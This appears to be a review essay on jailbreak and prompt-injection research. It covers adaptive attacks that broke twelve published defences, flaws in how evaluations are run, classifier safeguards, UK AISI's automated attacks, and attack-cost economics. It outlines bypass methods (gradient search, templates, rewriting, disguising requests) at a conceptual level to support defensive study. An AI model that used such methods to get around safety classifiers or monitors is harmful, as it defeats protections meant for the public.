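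A small, bounded problem shows how both can be true. Suppose an attacker may add exactly 20 tokens to a fixed request and can choose them freely from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible additions is

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

Now take a CIFAR-10 picture with the usual budget of 8/255. The attacker can move each of its 3,072 colour values up or down by as many as 8 steps, or leave it alone, which gives 17 options per value. Ignoring values near the ends of the scale, the number of possible pictures is

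17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰

The text attacker has far fewer options than the picture attacker but still can't try them all. A computer that had tested a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. Both attackers need something to guide the search, and the gradient is a much better guide for pictures because the attacker can adjust all 3,072 values at once and keep the changes small enough for the gradient to predict their effect.

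Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which lets the attacker compute a gradient for it. But moving those numbers a little in the best direction usually gives a point that matches no token, and the nearest real token may be too far away for the gradient's prediction to hold.

Greedy coordinate gradient, a well-known attack, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that starts with 20 exclamation marks. At each step it picks 256 promising replacements for each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. To change a single token, the attacker runs the model on 128 of these swaps and keeps the best.

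Carlini, Nasr and colleagues measured how poorly earlier attack programs searched for text that would make a language model produce a chosen output. They built puzzles on GPT-2, an early language model. In each puzzle, the program had to find text that made GPT-2 produce a rare continuation. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it is likely to close the bracket instead. Brute force had already found at least one solution to every puzzle, but the two programs tested solved only 11.1% and 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

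A failed attack by either program was therefore almost no evidence that a model was safe. The puzzles may even overstate how well the programs work, since they include only answers common enough for brute force to find, about one in a million. The input that breaks a well-trained chatbot may be much rarer.

By the time of the Harvard lecture, Carlini seemed a little more hopeful. According to Cakar's notes, Carlini thought language models were probably less hard to defend than image classifiers, partly because attackers usually can't compute gradients on commercial models. Carlini also thought the old rules had made attacks too easy. Both are reasons to expect weaker attackers, and neither would help if someone stole or published the model's weights.

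### What makes jailbreaks hard to study

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) develop Carlini's warning in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem that researchers had failed to solve. Carlini is a co-author, as is Florian Tramèr, who led the re-test of thirteen image defences.

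For ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, they gave the paper a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The abstract hardly changed and remains more cautious than the new title. In 2025 they warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress", and in 2026 they wrote that it "may be failing" to do so.

They list seven challenges, six of which they apply to jailbreaks.

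| Challenge | Image classifiers | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Defining success | The model gives a wrong label | Someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful |
| Bounding the attack | Each colour value moves by at most 8/255 | The attacker may write anything |
| Delimiting the data | Training and test pictures are separate | Not a major difficulty here |
| Searching for attacks | Programs follow the gradient | Text is discrete, and people often beat programs |
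| Building principled defences | Designers can rely on the bound | Developers mostly train against known attacks |
| Measuring harm and usefulness | Researchers count correct labels | Another language model often judges the answers |
| Reproducing results | Researchers share fixed models | Companies change their models without notice |

The lack of a bound on the attacker's input causes many of the other difficulties. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier is right to label it "dog", so researchers needed a rule to ensure that the altered picture still showed a cat. The ℓp ball provided one. A language model's instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever the prompt was, so there is no obvious reason to limit the prompt. But some successful prompts reveal no new weakness, such as one that pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.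 Researchers have no agreed rule for deciding which prompts count as attacks.

An attacker who has a language model's weights can also change the model, either by retraining it until it stops refusing or by removing parts of it. This attack would have been pointless in research on image classifiers, because anyone can make a classifier inaccurate by retraining it.

Using a language model as the judge can make a defence look better than it is. If a judge recognises 90 of every 100 harmful answers and a developer uses the same judge to filter a chatbot's output, the filter will block those 90 and let ten through. A benchmark that relies on this judge will miss the same ten and report that no harmful answers got through. Some judges make the opposite mistake and count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A developer can also get a perfect safety score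 with a model that refuses everything, so researchers have to measure usefulness too. They can't measure it fully, because people use chatbots for too many things to test them all.

The remaining challenge, defining which data counts, matters more in other research on language models. For example, researchers may want to know whether a company trained its model on the Harry Potter books, but a model that knows the plot might have learned it from reviews and Wikipedia.

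### Smaller problems that others can check

Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it aims at security or understanding, and they hold the two kinds to different standards. A paper that demonstrates a real vulnerability can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm exactly. A paper that aims at understanding should study a formal sub-problem, as researchers did with the ℓp ball.

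Schwinn and colleagues, who independently reached a similar view in 2025, say more about what the sub-problems should look like. Typical jailbreak experiments combine varied harmful requests, an attack optimized for a substitute goal, and a language model that judges the answers. Changing any of these can alter the score. Some benchmarks also count copying protected text as a failure, although developers don't train every model to refuse it. A low score may therefore reflect a developer's policy rather than a failure to resist attacks.

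They suggest testing one narrow behaviour at a time, such as whether an attacker can make the model use slurs, which a program can detect by searching the output for them. They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. An attack succeeds if it extracts the key, so nobody has to judge how harmful the answer is.

On pictures, if an attack failed even with no limit on how much it could change the image, that was a sign of a faulty test. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't carry over to language models, where even unrestricted attacks often fail unless people put in a lot of work. A hidden input also helps here because researchers know that at least one successful attack exists, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did with their puzzles.

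Their other recommendations are about how researchers compare results. They want academics to work mainly on open models and share leaderboards, and reviewers to discourage attacks without public code. They would also like companies to keep fixed versions of their commercial models available to researchers for a guaranteed period. One reason is that outsiders may not catch mistakes the way they did with image defences. Running large models is expensive, current attacks are inefficient, and few people have the money or the incentive to re-test someone else's defence.

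Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, had already proposed a problem of this kind. They separate defining unsafe outputs from preventing them, and make the definition trivial by treating an output as unsafe if it contains the word "purple". Existing defences that retrained the model or processed its input still failed.

The purple problem result is useful because nobody can blame the defences' failure on a vague definition. But the problem is difficult only if the defence has to work inside the model or on its input. A company protecting a product has no reason to accept that restriction, since it could search each answer for the word "purple" and block any that contained it.

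### Protecting the whole system

Eykholt and colleagues think image researchers accepted that restriction for too long. They looked at the 31 evasion defences in a software toolbox from IBM, which employs two of the researchers, and found that every one either changed the model or filtered its inputs. Websites, by contrast, protect passwords by locking the account and alerting someone after a few wrong guesses. Eykholt and colleagues want AI companies to treat suspicious queries similarly, and to have several layers of defence, so that if an attacker gets past one, another may stop them. They warn that research on generative AI may otherwise repeat the mistakes of the previous decade.

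These researchers also ask people who publish attacks to state what an attacker would need, including access to the model, feedback from it, and the number of failed attempts. If a company bans accounts after a few flagged prompts, an attack that triggers hundreds of flags is much less practical than one that triggers three. They say layered defences should also include a way to recover from attacks. One group they cite traced a poisoned model's misbehaviour back to the bad training data after the attack, instead of trying to block all bad data in advance.

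Apruzzese and colleagues, who had found that real attackers mostly use simple tricks, make four recommendations. Researchers should describe the attacker's relation to the whole system, estimate costs for both attacker and defender, work with companies, and release their code without fear of blame. Only half of the papers the team had read came with code, and the team suspected that fear of criticism was part of the reason. They cite DeepSec, a published evaluation platform with flawed results. Other researchers spotted some of the flaws because DeepSec's code had been released.

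A company should pay for a defence only if a successful attack would cost it much more. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 57% of the security papers they read tried to measure cost, but these papers often left out people's time and expertise. The researchers suggest estimating these from the time it takes to write the attack's code.

Cryptographers already measure security by how much work an attacker has to do. In the Harvard lecture, Carlini joked that they would call a cipher broken if an attack took 2¹²⁷ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, though either attack would outlast the universe. In machine learning, a defence seems to count as secure if the attack fails half the time.

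Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations in each attack. They record the average computation an attacker has used per request by the time half of 200 harmful requests have succeeded. A standard test gives the same score to a model that complies at once and one that complies on the tenth attempt.

| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
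|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 20 trillion operations | 400 trillion |
| Known templates, such as role play | 8 trillion | 23 trillion |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much computation on the larger model, but the templates take only about three times as much. An attacker will choose the method that takes less computation, so the smaller increase is the better measure of how much security improved. Both attacks also take very little computation. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need about four seconds for the largest computation in the table and a quarter of a second for the templates on the same model.

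Counting operations leaves out the time people spent inventing the templates, which Apruzzese and colleagues would want to include. That time is hard to assign because one person can write a template that thousands copy. The measure also leaves out the risk of losing an account.

### Do language models need a new toy problem?

Rando, Schwinn and their colleagues want researchers to agree on new simplified problems. Eykholt and colleagues think studying the model apart from its system was a large part of what went wrong. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar complaint about the ℓp ball in 2018. A newcomer who took both kinds of advice would have to decide whether to start by removing the complications of real products or by studying them.

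Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal to study narrow, simplified problems has risks. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time, which automated attacks had not revealed. Researchers who studied only a narrow problem might also have missed it. Models also improve so quickly that a solution to a simplified problem may soon be obsolete.

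The proposal is also hard to carry out. Rando and colleagues call for formal sub-problems, but they also say that a standard toy problem for prompt injection is inherently difficult to create and that jailbreaks have no bound comparable to the ℓp ball. The 20-token problem above is precisely defined, and resisting those additions is a minimum requirement for resisting all prompts. But a model could resist all 10¹⁰⁰ of them and still be jailbroken by a politely worded paragraph, much as digit classifiers failed when someone drew a line across the picture.

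Rando and colleagues consider four objections to their pessimism. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security. They reply that researchers who can't make progress on small, precise problems have little hope of making progress on large, vague ones.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the context, whereas a classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful question into several harmless ones. Some researchers hope to recognise harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity, but Rando and colleagues point out that similar detectors for altered pictures looked promising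 until someone attacked them properly.

Companies may also feel that they don't need a robust model if filters and monitoring make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that these measures protect users, but object that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret. This argument is stronger against secrecy than against layered defences, because a company can describe its filters to independent testers or publish a general plan of the system, as Facebook did for its spam defences.

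The last objection is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues say this may be true of typical attacks, but that most models still produce harmful answers under the strongest ones. They add that a rare success becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Whether the improvement counts as progress depends on the harm. Making a model hard enough to jailbreak that most scammers give up prevents a lot of fraud, but it offers little protection if a single success could help someone make a biological weapon.

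The claim that there is little hope for large problems without progress on small ones holds only if solving the large problem requires solving the small one. Preventing harm from prompt injection may not require it, because a developer can remove an email assistant's permission to transfer money, so that an attacker who fools the assistant still can't make it transfer any. Jailbreaks offer no such permission to remove, because the attacker wants the answer itself. The developer has to keep the knowledge out of the model, train the model to refuse, or block the answer before the user sees it.

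## Have language-model defences repeated the pattern?

Most published defences for language models have failed in much the same way as image defences did. The safeguards that companies run on their own products have a better record. Attackers still get past them, but bypassing the strongest safeguards now takes experts hours rather than minutes.

### Twelve more broken defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve well-known language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Carlini and Tramèr, who both took part, had spent years doing similar tests on image defences. The developers of most of the twelve had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had usually tested with a fixed list of older attacks or a standard attack program that was not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to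 each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

| Defence | How it works | Earlier attack success rate | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
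| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Near zero | Every case tested |

Nasr and colleagues measured the 1% figures themselves with a benchmark's fixed attacks. The other earlier figures come from the defences' developers.

The remaining eight defences did little better. PIGuard, a detector that screens inputs for hidden instructions, performed best, but attacks still beat it 71% of the time. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. Attacks not tailored to MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95%.

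Three of the defences failed because they trained a model on attacks prepared in advance, an approach that had not worked for images either.

The automated attack on the detectors had access to the detector's confidence about each input, which a company could hide. But more than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest, with limited feedback, and they succeeded too. The contestants found a successful attack in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them competed with one program. Even so, the result differs from image research, where simple programs beat defences far more reliably than people could.

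### Can researchers trust the success rates?

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) blame faulty evaluation for part of the slow progress on image robustness. They expect it to do more harm in work on language models, where experiments cost more and have more steps that can go wrong. One problem is that common jailbreak benchmarks have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, its true success rate could plausibly be from 42% to 58%. A defence that appears to cut the rate from 55% to 45% on a test of that size may have had no effect.

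Small technical choices also affect an attack's measured success rate. When Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model but changed details such as the conversation's formatting and the numerical precision of the model's weights, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation.

The language models that judge which answers are harmful are another source of error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four such judges with those of people on 6,642 answers, obtained by using five kinds of attack on four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge was right 45% of the time on answers that a Llama model gave to plain harmful requests.

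The sample makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. It includes only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these answers (about 22%) harmful.

False alarms like these favour attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones. After 100 attempts, the chance that the judge has flagged at least one is

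1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a judge mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one, the researcher records a jailbreak that did not happen. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before a correction for the judge's mistakes and the lowest afterwards. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer.

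False alarms of this kind make attacks look too strong, unlike the weak tests in image research, which usually made defences look too strong. But false alarms don't explain the twelve broken defences, because Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Safeguards around the model

Anthropic's main protection against jailbreaks is a set of separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and used it to generate training examples. One classifier checked the user's input, and another checked the answer as the model produced it. The system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23%. Testers found only one fully successful attack in more than 3,700 hours.

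*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that later testers had beaten this design by disguising either the request or the answer, so that a classifier that saw only one of them missed the meaning. The team, all from Anthropic, built a classifier that reads both together, then reduced the computation required. In the final version, a very small program monitors the protected model's internal activity and sends the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

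They paid people to attack four versions. In this table, a serious breach is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaches | Computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
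| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. It refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000, whereas robust image classifiers get several more pictures in every hundred wrong than ordinary classifiers do. The difference is partly because the language-model classifiers cover only a few narrow subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons, that ordinary users rarely ask about.

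The improvement in robustness is less certain than the savings. If the final version were no stronger than the one before it, we would expect about 1.7 serious breaches in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even if it were no stronger than the oldest version, that chance would be about 12%. These estimates assume that all attempts were equally skilled, which they weren't.

Soon afterwards, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests companies' models, broke Anthropic's classifiers with an automated attack. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries. A similar attack on the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries. Those costs exclude months of research. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack,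 even with UK AISI's help.

Defenders had also hoped that a jailbreak would at least make the model less useful. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that UK AISI's attack reduced the models' abilities by less than 5%, while avoiding Anthropic's latest classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model.

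### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested, but the effort required has increased. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed ten minutes to get biological-weapons help from the earlier model. The later one required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

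Two models are a small sample, and the hours depend on who is attacking and what they already know. Xander Davies, who leads the testers, called time "a pretty rough metric" in a 2025 talk. In Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, the other comparisons vary almost as much:

- One model held out for about five hours on biological misuse, but only ten minutes on other harmful subjects.
- The latest models from some companies took about five hours to break, and those from others took about 30 minutes.

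Davies attributed the gains to deliberate spending on safeguards. In a public attack contest, the models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted. Davies also warned that attackers had improved each time defenders did, and said the field was "a long way from cracking it".

Results from 2026 fit that warning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the testers got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI acknowledged that the testers had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks they had reported, but the testers expected further work to uncover similar ones.

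### What does an attack cost?

Experts can still break every model UK AISI has tested, so by the strictest standard nothing has improved. Nasr and colleagues deliberately applied that standard. They gave their attacks plenty of computing power and wrote that they were not studying how hard each defence was to break. They argued that a defence isn't really secure if someone can break it with a day's work on rented computers. But they also said that detectors are useful for stopping unskilled attackers.

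A small example shows how a broken defence can still do its job. Suppose a scammer can sell each answer from a jailbroken chatbot for $20, and asking for it costs $1. The company adds a filter. The scammer can get past it, but finding a way costs $3,000, and the company closes the gap after 100 answers. Each answer now costs

$3,000 / 100 + $1 = $31

so the scammer loses $11 on every sale and gives up. A researcher who asked only whether an attack could succeed would call the filter broken. If the company were slower and let 1,000 answers through, each would cost $4 and the scam would pay again. The filter would do nothing to stop someone who needed a single answer for a weapon and was willing to spend $3,000 on it.

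Ehghaghi and colleagues found cases in which success rates hide differences in how much computation an attack needs. One attack uses a second language model to rewrite a request after each refusal. Within ten queries, it succeeded on 99% of requests to a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and on 97% of requests to one with 7 billion. But by the time half the requests had succeeded, the attack had used 2.5 times as much computation on the larger model.

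Measuring the computation an attack needs, rather than only its success rate, can also make a defence look worse. Extra safety training on another Qwen model cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75%. But the attack that needed the least computation on that model used ready-made templates, and the training raised the computation it needed by only about 16%. The training would therefore do little to hinder an attacker who switched to templates. The experiments used an automated judge, whose mistakes may affect both measures.

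In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated dollar costs for four leading models. They combined publicly known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks and had experts assemble 500 more. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
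|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the two models that resisted attack, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Attackers can switch to a less secure model when those two refuse, so a company's spending on safeguards protects the public less while comparable models remain easy to break.

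The $14,000 figure is also a lower bound only for this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from a model's responses, which are the kind that broke the twelve published defences. UK AISI had already broken GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking before the model's release. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked on either model. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. The leaderboard can identify models that fall to cheap, known methods, but it is little help in comparing the strongest models.

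For some harms, a government may decide that one successful attack is too many. An alleged jailbreak that worked only for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

### Who gains more from extra computation?

Attackers and defenders can both buy more computing power, so which side has the advantage depends partly on who gains more from it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on simple classification tasks such as spotting spam. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut an attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

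They then measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against a spam filter. For each size of model, the results roughly follow

attack computation = c × (training computation)^s

where c and s are constants estimated from the results. In every case s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. Attackers therefore gain ground when both sides increase their spending at the same rate.

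Larger models had a higher c, so attacks on them took more compute to begin with. If that continues, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This projection goes beyond the sizes tested, and it depends on the defender continuing to increase both model size and the amount of training.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on a task that compared word lengths, larger models were no safer. Models trained against harmful text at the end of a message did not reliably resist it at the beginning, whatever their size.

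Howe and colleagues mostly studied classifiers, and their strongest attack needed the model's weights. Their results show more about how adversarial training fares against gradient attacks than about commercial chatbots with several layers of protection.

### What companies can do that the old rules forbade

In image research, the defender usually gave attackers a fixed model, including its weights, and allowed unlimited attempts to fool it. A company that runs its own chatbot can keep the weights private, count the attempts, ban the attacker and change the defence. Much of the extra effort that attackers now need comes from measures like these, which would not have raised a CIFAR-10 model's score on a robustness leaderboard.

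UK AISI's attack on GPT-5 shows how much monitoring might add to the cost of an attack. The testers used accounts that OpenAI had agreed not to ban. If half of their 800,000 queries had set off an alarm, and OpenAI had closed each ordinary account after 100 alarms, an attacker would have needed 4,000 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would have cost $20,000, nearly a hundred times what the testers spent. A criminal might find cheaper accounts, or an attack that sets off fewer alarms. Still, UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop this method, so it recommends looking for patterns across many queries.

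Fast repairs help too. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections against the attack after UK AISI warned them and before it published the results. But a repair may stop one jailbreak without stopping the method used to find it, so companies have to keep testing.

Keeping the weights secret has helped less than one might expect. It deprives attackers of gradients, but UK AISI's automated attack needed only the classifier's decision to block or allow each query.

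None of this protects a model whose weights anyone can download. Its users can switch off the monitoring as well as the refusals, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. Davies found such models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers could remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. UK AISI has seen early evidence that this can work without damaging the model's harmless abilities, but does not yet know how effective it would be in practice.
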